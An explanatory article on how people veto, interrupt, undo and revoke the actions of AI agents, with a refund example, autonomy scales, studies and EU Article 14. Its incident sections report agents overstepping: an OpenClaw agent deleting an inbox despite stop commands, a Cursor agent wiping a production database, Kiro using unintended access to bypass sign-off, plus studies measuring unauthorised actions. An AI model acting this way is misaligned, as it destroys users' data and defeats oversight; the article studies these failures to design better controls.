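# Human override and changing levels of autonomy in systems where people and AI agents share decisions

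## What it means to override an agent and to change its autonomy

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf, for example by editing files, booking appointments, answering customers or moving money. The people it acts for normally keep some power over its decisions. Human override means using that power to block a decision, halt it partway or reverse it afterwards. An agent's level of autonomy is how far it may go in choosing and acting without a person. In some systems that level can change during operation, which researchers call adjustable autonomy. Engineers worked on both ideas in the 1970s for remote-controlled undersea vehicles and later for robots, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

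Suppose a shop lets an agent handle complaints, and a customer writes that an €80 kettle arrived broken. The agent can add €80 of store credit to the customer's account, which the shop can remove as long as the customer has not spent it. Or it can send €80 to the customer's bank. Once that transfer has gone through, the shop cannot, for practical purposes, reverse it and can only ask for the money back.

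### The timeline of one decision

The decision begins as a proposal. The agent has read the order, concluded that the shop owes a refund and picked an action, but nothing outside the agent has changed yet. The agent commits to the decision when it sends the instruction to the accounts system or the bank. After that, the refund will go through unless someone stops it. The decision then takes effect: the balance rises, the customer gets an email, and the customer buys a toaster with the credit. If the decision was wrong, someone may later discover the error, for example when a supervisor notices that the shop already refunded this kettle last week.

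Discovery has no fixed place in this sequence, and what the supervisor can do depends mostly on where it falls.

If she notices before commitment, she can veto the refund. A system can use an approval gate, where the agent waits for her consent and her silence blocks the refund. It can also use a veto window, where the agent announces the refund and goes ahead unless she objects within, say, ten minutes. Both make the customer wait. The loss that builds up while a decision is pending is called the decision's wait cost.

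Interruption comes later, while the action is under way. A single store credit goes through too quickly to interrupt, but suppose the whole batch of kettles was faulty and the agent is issuing credits to 400 customers. A supervisor who presses stop after 150 prevents the other 250 credits but does not reverse those already issued. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents. In one, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent running on the OpenClaw software start to mass-delete her Gmail inbox. It continued despite her repeated stop commands. By the time she reached her computer and killed the process, more than 200 emails were permanently lost.

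Undoing an action means restoring the state that existed before it. The shop can undo a store credit by taking €80 off the balance, but only until the customer spends the money. The period in which this is possible is called the undo window. The bank transfer has no undo window, so the shop can only use compensation, a later action that offsets the effect without restoring the earlier state. For example, it could deduct €80 from the next refund it owes the same customer. Refunds are the most familiar kind of compensation. A customer whom the shop overcharged gets the money back, but has still gone a week without it.

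A decision is reversible if someone with the authority to undo its effects can do so within a stated time and at a stated cost, and irrevocable if nobody available can. The time matters because a shop that can take back a credit on Monday may be unable to on Tuesday.

The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected give some idea of how the timeline goes wrong in practice. In 152 of the 695, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In another group of 60 the error was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop the action before it took effect, and in 54 of those the agent was leading the work rather than contributing under a person's direction. In one of them, a coding agent in the editor Cursor deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. A stop button is of little use at that speed; a gate in front of the deletion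 might have been. (These are counts of what people reported to two public repositories, so they are no guide to how often agents fail in general.)

Other texts divide these powers differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" for the power to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, so the term covers both interruption and undo. Its practical guidance still separates the two, making whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reverting the agent's effects when necessary, as well as for halting it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for governing robots, offers five modes of human authority, ranging from approval before execution, through pausing and direct takeover, to "review-only", which is inspection after the fact. Inspection alone gives people no means of acting on what they find.

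### One decision, or all the later ones

Veto, interruption and undo each apply to a decision the agent has already made. If the supervisor takes back the credit for the kettle, the agent may later issue the same mistaken credit to someone else. To prevent that, she needs a fourth power, revocation, which withdraws the agent's authority to make certain kinds of decisions in the future. The shop might remove the agent's access to bank transfers but still let it issue store credit. A milder revocation could let the agent keep making transfers but send any above €50 to an approval gate.

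Revoking the agent's authority does not reverse transfers it has already sent. The shop has to decide separately whether revocation also cancels transfers the agent has queued but not yet sent.

Two of the incidents show how hard it can be to take authority back completely, since people can revoke only what they know an agent has. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning cached material from more than 20,000 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub after their owners had made them private. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, which nobody had meant to give it. That access let it skip the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes. It deleted and recreated an environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues classify both incidents as cases where a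 grant of authority outlives or outgrows its purpose.

### Permission is a separate matter from undoing

An authorised action is not necessarily a safe one. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to use a tool is no evidence that anyone can undo a mistake made with it, and they then sort agents' actions into finer classes of reversibility. In the shop, a bank transfer is irrevocable however carefully the supervisor approves it, but she can take back store credit the same afternoon, even if the agent issued it without approval. In another case from the incident collection, an agent exploring a booking system used its access to remove another member from a waitlist. That access did not let it restore the member's place, which it reported when its user asked it to reverse the removal.

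*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) gives designers the rule that the approval process determines who must consent to an action, while reversibility depends on the action itself. It lists payments among the actions that are hard to undo. An approval gate on bank transfers therefore makes a wrong transfer less likely but no easier to recover. To make transfers easier to recover, the shop would have to change the action, for instance by having the agent create a pending payment that someone releases later.

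Whether an action can be reversed also depends on who is trying to reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi ask what a particular person or system can restore with the authority and recovery tools it already has, which seems better than treating reversibility as a property of the action itself. For example, an administrator with backups can recover a deleted file that a user without them can't.

Permission also differs from independence. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy separately from permission because an agent may have permission to take part in an action but still have to wait for a human before it goes ahead. The shop's agent is allowed to prepare transfers, but a separate setting determines whether it can send them alone. Neither setting changes whether anyone can get the money back.

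### Levels of autonomy

The best-known scale has ten steps and comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The middle column below paraphrases the steps as later authors usually reprint them, and the right-hand column applies them to the kettle.

| Step | Who does what | The supervisor's position |
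|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything, with no help | She reads the complaint and settles it alone |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options | She sees credit, transfer, replacement, refusal |
| 3 | The computer narrows them to a few | She chooses between credit and transfer |
| 4 | The computer suggests one | She sees "store credit" and issues it, or doesn't |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | One click from her issues the credit |
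| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | She has ten minutes to object |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | She gets a notice of every credit |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request | She finds out if she asks |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to | She hears of the credits that the agent picks out |
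| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the person | She has no part in it |

Step 5 is the approval gate and step 6 the veto window. If the supervisor is at lunch, the action waits for her at step 5 but goes ahead at step 6. From step 7 on, she can no longer veto an action and can only undo it, so her control depends mostly on whether the action is reversible. Steps 7 to 9 differ only in how she learns of an action, and therefore in how early she can discover it. A one-day undo window is very useful at step 7 but may be useless at step 9, because she may not learn of the action in time.

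A single number for autonomy doesn't show which parts of the work the agent does, however. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have a different level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. One shop might let the agent look up orders and work out what the customer is owed, but leave the choice of remedy to the supervisor. Another might have the supervisor examine the photographs of the broken kettle herself and let the agent do everything after that. Averaging the four levels could give both shops the same score, but the supervisor in the second shop would probably spot a faked photograph, while the one in the first would have to rely on the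 agent's assessment.

Levels can also differ from task to task. The same agent might sit at step 7 for store credit and step 5 for transfers, which is sensible because the shop can take back store credit more easily than a transfer. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) still treats the ten-step scale as the canonical example of its kind, and adds the same caveat about the four functions.

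Among the scales written for present-day AI agents, the one by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, has found some use; *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' agents by risk, adopts it whole. It names five levels after the role left to the user:

- An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on demand.
- A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its part at any time.
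- A consultant gives feedback and preferences to an agent that leads. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve or needs a signature for a consequential action.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Feng and colleagues argue that the developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy. A very capable agent can have low autonomy because it must consult its user before each action, and an agent that can only call a calculator can run all day unsupervised. They use "agency" for the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends heavily on the agent's tools. On this view, taking the transfer tool away from the shop's agent reduces its agency, while requiring approval each time it uses the tool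 reduces its autonomy.

Their scale has no separate level for the timed veto of step 6, because an approver must consent and an observer can object only by shutting everything down. Safin and Balta adapt the same five roles, but their top-level observer monitors and can intervene. Knowing that an agent runs "at level 5" is therefore not enough to tell whether a person can stop a single action, or how.

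### Who changes the level

Adjustable autonomy comes in three forms, depending on who sets the level. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), a review of how people control groups of robots, gives the usual names. In an adaptable system, the person sets the level, as when the supervisor switches approvals back on before the Christmas rush. In an adaptive system, the machine sets it, as when a sudden run of kettle complaints makes the agent's software start asking for approval. In a mixed-initiative system, either can set it. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (2021) also allows an external party to set it, which in the shop's case could be a payment company that caps what the agent may send.

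The robot experiment in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) illustrates the distinction. The robot had two levels of autonomy. The operator could drive it with a joystick, or click a point on a map and let the robot find its own way there. Under human-initiative control, only the operator could switch between the levels. Under mixed-initiative control, the robot's software could also switch, and the researchers had trained it on the moments when earlier operators had chosen to switch.

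A change of level is broader than a transfer of control, which passes the right to make one particular decision from agent to person or back, but some cases fit both descriptions. Safin and Balta describe a system that sorts and forwards a public office's incoming documents by itself, but sends an item to a human expert when the system's confidence is low. They record this as a drop from level 5 to level 4 for that item alone. It could equally be called a transfer of control with the level unchanged, and the rules for when the transfer should happen are the same under either description.

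In its strict robotics sense, "mixed initiative" means that each team member has the authority to seize control from the other. In a shop, this would let the agent take over a refund from the supervisor, which few shops would want. The right to lower the agent's autonomy and the right to raise it can instead belong to different parties. For example, the agent might be free to hand any complaint to the supervisor, while only she can raise the amount it may pay out without asking. Mirsky and colleagues similarly caution that an agent's pursuit of greater autonomy should not replace respect for the limits its user has chosen.

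## Stopping or vetoing an action before it takes effect

The supervisor's best protection against a mistaken €80 refund is to catch it before the shop's agent sends the money to the customer's bank. She can do that at an approval gate, during a veto window or, if the agent is working through a batch, by interrupting it. Only the approval gate stops the refund if she does nothing.

### The approval gate

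The agent fully prepares the transfer, and the software holds it and shows the supervisor an approval request. A useful request includes the amount, the account, the complaint behind the refund and a warning that the shop can't get the money back. She can approve the transfer, reject it or correct it, for example if the kettle cost €18, not €80. While this refund waits, the agent can work on other complaints.

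Designers have to decide what triggers the pause. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, where the agent always stops at a fixed step, from escalation, where the agent stops on its own assessment, for example because its confidence is low or the inputs contradict each other. Escalation interrupts the supervisor less often, but it misses errors the agent is confident about. A checkpoint is therefore the safer choice for bank transfers. With checkpoints, an auditor also knows in advance which steps a person had to review.

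Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose a design that blocks an agent's next tool call (a request to another program, such as a shop's payment system) whenever something the call requires is missing, and identifies what is missing. What the agent should do next depends on what that is. If a manager tells an agent to give Sarah a bonus, the agent has to ask which Sarah and how much. If it can't tell whether its last action worked, it should run one limited check and hand over to a person if that doesn't settle the matter. It needs permission only when the next step would create a binding commitment or a high-impact change that nobody has explicitly approved, and it should spell out the consequences when it asks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want a policy attached to particular tools to define "high impact", so that the model doesn't have to guess from the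 wording of a request.

Keeping questions apart from requests for permission seems wise, since people who face too many approval requests start to click through them.

The preliminary test covered 144 scenarios and seven families of models. Checks that ran outside the model blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions, and usability was 75–92% on scenarios where the agent had authority to act. Roughly one hazardous action in ten got through, and the checks obstructed some legitimate work. Designers can adjust the balance between these two errors, but this test gives no reason to think they can eliminate both.

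Agents may need outside checks partly because of how developers score them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Kapoor and colleagues' observation that tests of web agents give a zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks the user's credit card. An agent that guesses a missing detail and happens to be right can get full marks.

A gate can fail even when the supervisor reads every request carefully. A gate on a shop's transfer tool doesn't protect the shop if the agent can also edit the list of payments that the bank collects each evening. The action may also change after she approves it, for example if the agent looks up the account number again and finds a different one. To prevent this, the software should tie her approval to one amount and one account, and require new approval if either changes. If she is on holiday and nobody covers for her, a correct refund can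 be delayed for a week.

### The veto window

Here the supervisor sees a notice that the agent will send an €80 refund to a specified account at 14:10 unless she objects. Refunds still go out when she is busy, but the system treats her silence as consent, and the software often can't distinguish agreement from a notice she never saw.

The chance of a veto in a window of length T is the chance that she notices the proposal, judges it and gets her reply in within T. Let N, J and R be the times these steps take. She also has to recognise the mistake when she looks at it. If she does so with probability q, regardless of how long the steps take, then for a wrong refund

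P(veto) = q × P(N + J + R ≤ T).

Suppose she needs two minutes to judge a refund and one to reply, and the time until she next looks at her notices follows an exponential distribution with an average of ten minutes, meaning she is equally likely to look at any moment. A ten-minute window leaves her seven minutes to notice, so she has a 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%, chance of replying in time. A thirty-minute window raises that to 93%. If she recognises four out of five wrong refunds, the chance that she vetoes one is about 40% with the shorter window and 75% with the longer one.

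A longer window can't raise the figure above 80%, because she would let the remaining errors through even with more time. It also makes every customer with a valid claim wait thirty minutes. If the window is under three minutes, she can't stop any errors, however attentive she is.

At some hours, protection is far below these averages. A window that works well on a quiet afternoon gives almost no protection at three in the morning, and if a fault in the agent produces fifty wrong refunds that night, all fifty will probably go out. Protection also drops in busy periods. If twenty proposals arrive together and each takes her three minutes, she can review only three in the ten-minute window, and the agent sends the other seventeen without review. An approval gate would have held all twenty, but the last customer would have waited an hour.

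A shop can fix some of this by starting the clock only when the supervisor opens the notice, or by running it only during her shift. While nobody is looking, either change turns the window into an approval gate, with the same delays. A well-worded notice helps with a different part of the formula. The supervisor can judge "Second refund for this order" faster than an order number, and the clearer wording probably raises q as well.

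### Interruption and safe stopping points

To interrupt a batch, the supervisor needs a log or running total to watch and a way to stop the work. The agent keeps working while she watches, decides and reaches for the control.

The faster an agent acts, the more damage it can do before someone stops it. If it acts at a steady rate, the number of further actions is roughly that rate multiplied by the total time the person takes to order a stop and the system takes to halt. An agent that issues a credit every two seconds will issue fifteen more if stopping it takes half a minute. The coding agent that deleted a company's production database needed far less than half a minute. Interruption is therefore most useful for work done in many small steps, where the early steps reveal the error and most of the damage is still to come.

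Halting at the wrong moment can do harm of its own. Suppose the shop is moving customers' credit to a new accounts system, and for each customer the agent removes the balance from the old record and then writes it to the new one. If the stop falls between the two steps, the customer has no credit in either system. Databases have a standard remedy for this, the transaction, which groups several changes so that the database applies all of them or none. If the agent halts partway through, the database discards the unfinished changes and the old balance stands. But this protects only what is inside the transaction. If the agent has already emailed the customer about the new balance, the database can't withdraw the email. (An agent that sends the email last avoids the problem.)

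An immediate halt can be even more dangerous in traffic. A self-driving car that stops as soon as someone presses the stop button may end up stationary in the fast lane of a motorway. It is usually safer for the car to drive on for a few seconds and stop on the hard shoulder. The safest response depends on the road and the fault. If the car can no longer detect other vehicles, changing lanes may be more dangerous than stopping where it is.

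Engineers can deal with this by defining safe stopping points, where the agent can halt without leaving anything dangerous or inconsistent behind. Pressing stop then records a request, and the software checks for one at each safe point. If it finds one, it finishes or cancels the current step, halts, and reports how far it got. In the batch of store credits, a safe point comes after each credit and its email, so the supervisor waits about two seconds. An hour-long data migration may have no safe point in the middle, in which case she would have to choose between letting it finish and cancelling all of it.

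An agent that stops only at safe points can take as long to stop as the longest stretch between them, so designers have a reason to break work into small units. They also need to decide what checks for a stop request. If the model has to notice the request and find a good place to stop, stopping depends on the component that has just gone wrong. A separate program can do this more reliably. As a last resort, a person can kill the agent's process and accept whatever mess it leaves, which is usually a smaller loss than letting the agent keep deleting files that nobody can restore.

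### Limits in words and limits outside the model

A shop can write "never transfer more than €50 without asking" into the agent's instructions, but this works only if the model follows the rule every time. The shop can instead set up the payment system to reject any transfer above €50 that the supervisor hasn't approved. That limit holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the agent has no other way to access the money.

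In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's alignment director. Tom's Hardware reported in *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* that she had asked the agent to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She was relying on an instruction that amounted to an approval gate, but nothing outside the model enforced it. She told the agent twice to stop, in different words, before running to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb", as she wrote in a post quoted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026).

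The likely cause is compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the agent's software condenses the earlier text, and details can be lost. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the condensed text probably left out her order to wait but kept the task of clearing out the inbox. She had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where her instructions worked, and she later called it a "rookie mistake" to have trusted them with the real one. If compaction was the cause, the small trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it only appears once there is enough mail.

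Her stop messages apparently had the same weakness as her original instruction: they worked only if the model read and followed them. Commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If so, a shorter message might have worked, but a control that depends on exact wording is hard to use in a hurry. Killing the process did not depend on the model following an instruction. Afterwards the agent wrote her rule into a memory file that survives compaction, which makes the rule harder to lose, but the model still has to follow it. Enforcing the rule would mean giving the agent read-only access to the inbox and having a separate program delete only the messages she has ticked.

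In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed their users' authorisation when nothing enforces the limit. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, collected 44 documented cases of this and built 286 tasks from them. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools). They deliberately left the unauthorised action possible, but always provided a permitted way to finish the task.

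Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and framework. In one task, a user wanted an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum about it. The agent found the correct fix, but it also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task, almost exactly the overall rate, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would miss most of these cases. Extra reasoning effort hardly changed the rate. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often than malicious instructions planted in their material did (23.5% against 17.6%), so better defences against attackers would leave much of the problem in place.

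Agents overstepped their limits in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the simulated user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. The association held when Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task, but it doesn't establish that asking reduced violations. Some tasks may have had more obvious limits, which would make an agent more likely both to ask and to comply. Consulting the user also doesn't give the user a veto if the agent can still act regardless of the answer.

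The researchers built the tasks around temptations that had already led agents to overstep, so the 19.2% doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. *SNARE* (2026) found nearly the same rate for coding agents, 19.51% over 10,000 runs, but it also generates scenarios to draw out this behaviour. The agreement is probably a coincidence. Still, both results show that unauthorised actions are common enough under realistic pressure that a company shouldn't rely on a written rule to prevent an irrevocable one.

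Written limits still help a good deal. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. They wrote two otherwise identical versions of each prompt, with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to touch. Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios without the statement and in none with it. Their significance test implies 13 oversteps in about 76 scenarios, so a true rate of a few per cent with the statement would still fit the data. Removing the statement raised the rate of overstepping by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model they compared across frameworks.

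The amount of text the agent had to process after receiving the limit may explain why these results differ from Yue's experience. In the coding tests, the limit was in the prompt, probably with little text after it to push it out of the agent's context. Yue's limit had to last through a very large inbox. A clear statement of scope takes almost no effort and is worth writing, but it protects least on the long jobs where the supervisor is least likely to be watching.

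How often an agent oversteps also depends on the framework around the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product it ran in. OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, had rates of 0.2–4.5% across the models tested, while three products that are more permissive had rates of 5.4–27.7%. Qu and colleagues had switched off the permission gates for these tests, so the differences don't directly measure how much an enforced gate would help. They suggest, however, that a company can change an agent's behaviour considerably without changing the model.

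Enforcement has weaknesses too. Software can easily apply a rule like "no transfers above €50", but it has no simple test for "don't delete anything I might want later". An agent given permission to delete files so that it can tidy a folder can use the same permission to delete the wrong ones. An enforced gate also protects only against agents that have to go through it, and Amazon's Kiro did not. For the kettle refunds, the shop would do best to let the payment system enforce the limit on amounts and use written instructions for matters of judgement, such as which complaints deserve a second look. None of these tests was designed to show whether a more capable agent might have reason to work around the limit on purpose.

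### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will make some of these powers compulsory for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply such systems so that the people overseeing them can decide, in any particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Those people must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so people may disagree about how much control a given system needs.

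The wording about a safe state allows a system to finish or cancel a step before it halts, but the article doesn't define a safe state. The power to reverse an output also doesn't guarantee that anyone can reverse its effects.

Article 14 does not generally require an approval gate. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

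As of December 2026, none of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent that only handles refunds for broken kettles would probably fall under neither annex.

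Systems already on the market before those dates are generally exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, confirms the two starting dates. It adds that the standards bodies have so far published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies that must build a stop button by the end of 2027 therefore still lack an official technical standard for halting a system safely.

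## Undoing an action afterwards, and which actions cannot be undone

A stop button cannot reverse a mistaken €80 credit that the shop's agent has already issued, so the supervisor has to put the customer's account back as it was. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: someone has recorded the old state in full, the person who wants it back can already restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change, received it or acted on it.

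An audit log often meets only the first requirement. It shows that the balance used to be €12, but the reader may not be allowed to change the balance. The requirement about outsiders is the hardest to meet. The shop emails customers about new credit, so strictly speaking, the credit stops being exactly reversible when the customer opens the email, even though the supervisor can still remove the money. Waghmare and Sufi ignore incidental notifications like this one and ask whether someone can restore the account itself. They treat a message differently if its purpose is to inform an outsider, because deleting it doesn't make the reader forget it.

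Whether a person can undo an action depends on their authority, how much time has passed, and what other people have done since. Saved copies expire, and colleagues edit the file that someone wants to restore.

Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the software, so a designer can't tell from the name "close tab" whether the user will lose a draft. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held half-written text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from a plain text box, Safari didn't, and none of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor. Waghmare and Sufi automated Safari differently, so the browser itself may not explain the difference.

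### Restoring a saved copy

The simplest way to undo an action is to save a snapshot beforehand and restore it afterwards. Nobody has to work out what the agent did, which is useful if it did something unexpected. But the snapshot has to cover everything the agent changed. Anthropic's Claude Code takes a snapshot before each user prompt, but only of files it changes with its own editing tools. Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo changes it made through shell commands, or most edits by the helper agents it starts. By default, Claude Code deletes the snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one.

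Restoring a copy also discards whatever anyone has done since. Suppose the agent edits a file, a colleague adds a paragraph, and the supervisor then restores the original. The agent's mistake is gone, but so is the colleague's paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of restoring on four small text files, and all four files gave the same results:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Remove only the agent's change |
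|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | File left alone | Agent's change removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | File left alone | File left alone |

The right-hand column uses a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to identify the agent's changes. Leaving the file alone protects the colleague's work, but a person then has to fix the mistake. If the software couldn't save a copy first, it withheld the agent's edit.

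A test of an undo method therefore needs to check both that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work survived. The method that destroyed the colleague's work would have scored perfectly on a test that only compared the file with the original.

### Reversing the change itself

The shop can avoid some of these losses by reversing the agent's change instead of restoring the old state. Say the balance was €12, the agent added €80, and the customer then redeemed a €20 gift card, which brought it to €112. Restoring the saved balance of €12 would erase the gift card credit. Subtracting €80 leaves the correct balance of €32.

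To make an action reversible, the software has to record how to undo it as it happens. In *The Transaction Concept*, an early account of database transactions, Gray (1981) compared this undo log to the string that Theseus unrolled in the Labyrinth, which led him back to the entrance but could not bring the Minotaur back to life. Gray called actions like dispensing cash "real" because nobody can undo them. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, describes STRATUS, a recent system for AI agents that keeps its actions in a stack so that a separate undo agent can work back through them.

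A command that normally undoes an action may sometimes fail. Waghmare and Sufi tested six tools for Git, which stores successive versions of a project's files, and SQLite, a small database program. Undoing an ordinary Git commit (a saved version) restored everything they measured. If the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the same command failed to restore Git's record of the pending merge. If a colleague had made a later commit, the command to go back one version removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's commit in place. The colleague's file was still on disk.

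In SQLite, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. The researchers then undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This returned the database to its exact original state, but it also deleted the other person's row.

A conditional reversal did better. After the agent changed a value in an existing table, the researchers' code restored the old value only if the row still held what the agent had written. This preserved later edits to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, the code did nothing, so the agent's mistake could remain, but nobody lost work without knowing it.

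The Git and SQLite tests covered 16 situations, each with two versions of the text. The researchers chose these situations to probe particular claims about recovery. The tests show how undo can fail, but not how often it does in practice. The later edit always came before the undo began, so it is unclear what would happen if two people wrote at the same moment.

### Compensating for a sequence of actions

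A task may have several steps, some of which have no exact inverse. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long database task into short transactions that other work can run between, since one long transaction holds up everyone who needs the same records. Either every step succeeds, or the database runs compensating transactions for the steps that had already gone through. If Cᵢ compensates for step Tᵢ, and the task fails after step j, the full sequence is

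T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Suppose the agent reserves a replacement kettle, books a courier and then finds that the customer's address is invalid. It undoes these steps in reverse order, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. It cancels the courier first, perhaps for a fee, and then releases the kettle. If it released the kettle first, a courier might arrive with nothing to collect.

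How far compensation should go is a matter of policy. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods. The sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop has to decide whether to cancel the order, whether to keep the address, and whether to give store credit or a full refund. The alternative to compensation is to reverse every transaction that relied on the sale, then every transaction that relied on those, and the number of reversals can grow quickly. Compensation leaves the later transactions in place, which is often what the shop wants. Korth and colleagues also require a compensating transaction to finish once it has started.

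SagaLLM applies the same idea to agents built on language models. According to *POLAR*, it prepares the compensations when it constructs the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. A language model generates the recovery logic, so the logic can presumably contain mistakes too, but preparing it early gives someone a chance to check it.

Compensation is least useful for the actions people most want to undo. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes compensation as weaker than prevention for irreversible payments, messages, disclosures and physical actions. If the shop emails one customer's address to another, it can send a correction, but the second customer will still have the address.

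### Holding effects back until the task is settled

The agent's software can instead delay the irreversible steps until everything else has worked. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. The agent makes the reservations immediately because they can be cancelled, though the hotel charges a fee for cancelling. Atomix, the software layer between the agent and its tools, holds the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

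The researchers tested this on 500 emails that should not have been sent because the task had failed, timed out or otherwise become invalid. A system that relied on compensation sent 400 of them, one that went back to a checkpoint and retried sent 200, and Atomix sent none. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a separate set that should have been sent, so Atomix wasn't simply blocking everything. Two other methods that held messages back also sent none of the invalid emails, but they needed more custom code for each tool.

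Somebody still has to label the irreversible actions for the software. In a test with deliberately mislabelled emails, Atomix let 300 of the 500 go out. A task with two irreversible steps is also difficult, because the first may go through before the second fails.

A bigger limitation for the shop is that a task can finish without errors and still be wrong. If the agent misreads a complaint and completes every step of the refund, holding the transfer until the end only delays the loss. Atomix lets a designer add a check before the final release but doesn't define what that check should be. *MemTX* (2026), a design for agents' stored memories, handles part of this problem by blocking a refund until the belief that the customer is eligible has passed its own checks. How well it works depends on those checks, or on a person reviewing the refund while the software holds it.

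### Rolling back the agent's memory

Some agent software has a "rewind" function that mainly affects the agent itself. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's epistemic state, meaning its context and beliefs, from the state of the world. The shop can always roll back the epistemic state by cutting text from the agent's context. If it cuts the last ten messages, the agent may have no record of the €80 transfer, but the money is still in the customer's account.

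According to *Rewind sessions for agents*, a guide to Google's agent-building software, the model effectively forgets the interactions that the user rewinds, but the developer is responsible for restoring any external systems. Claude Code lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both.

An agent that has lost its record of a payment may make it again. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested how five widely used agent frameworks resume a stopped run. According to its documentation, CrewAI does not repeat completed work, but in the test it repeated completed steps that had outside effects. LangGraph did not repeat work after an ordinary pause, but after a crash it repeated work it had already recorded as done. LlamaIndex Workflows warns developers to make earlier steps safe to repeat.

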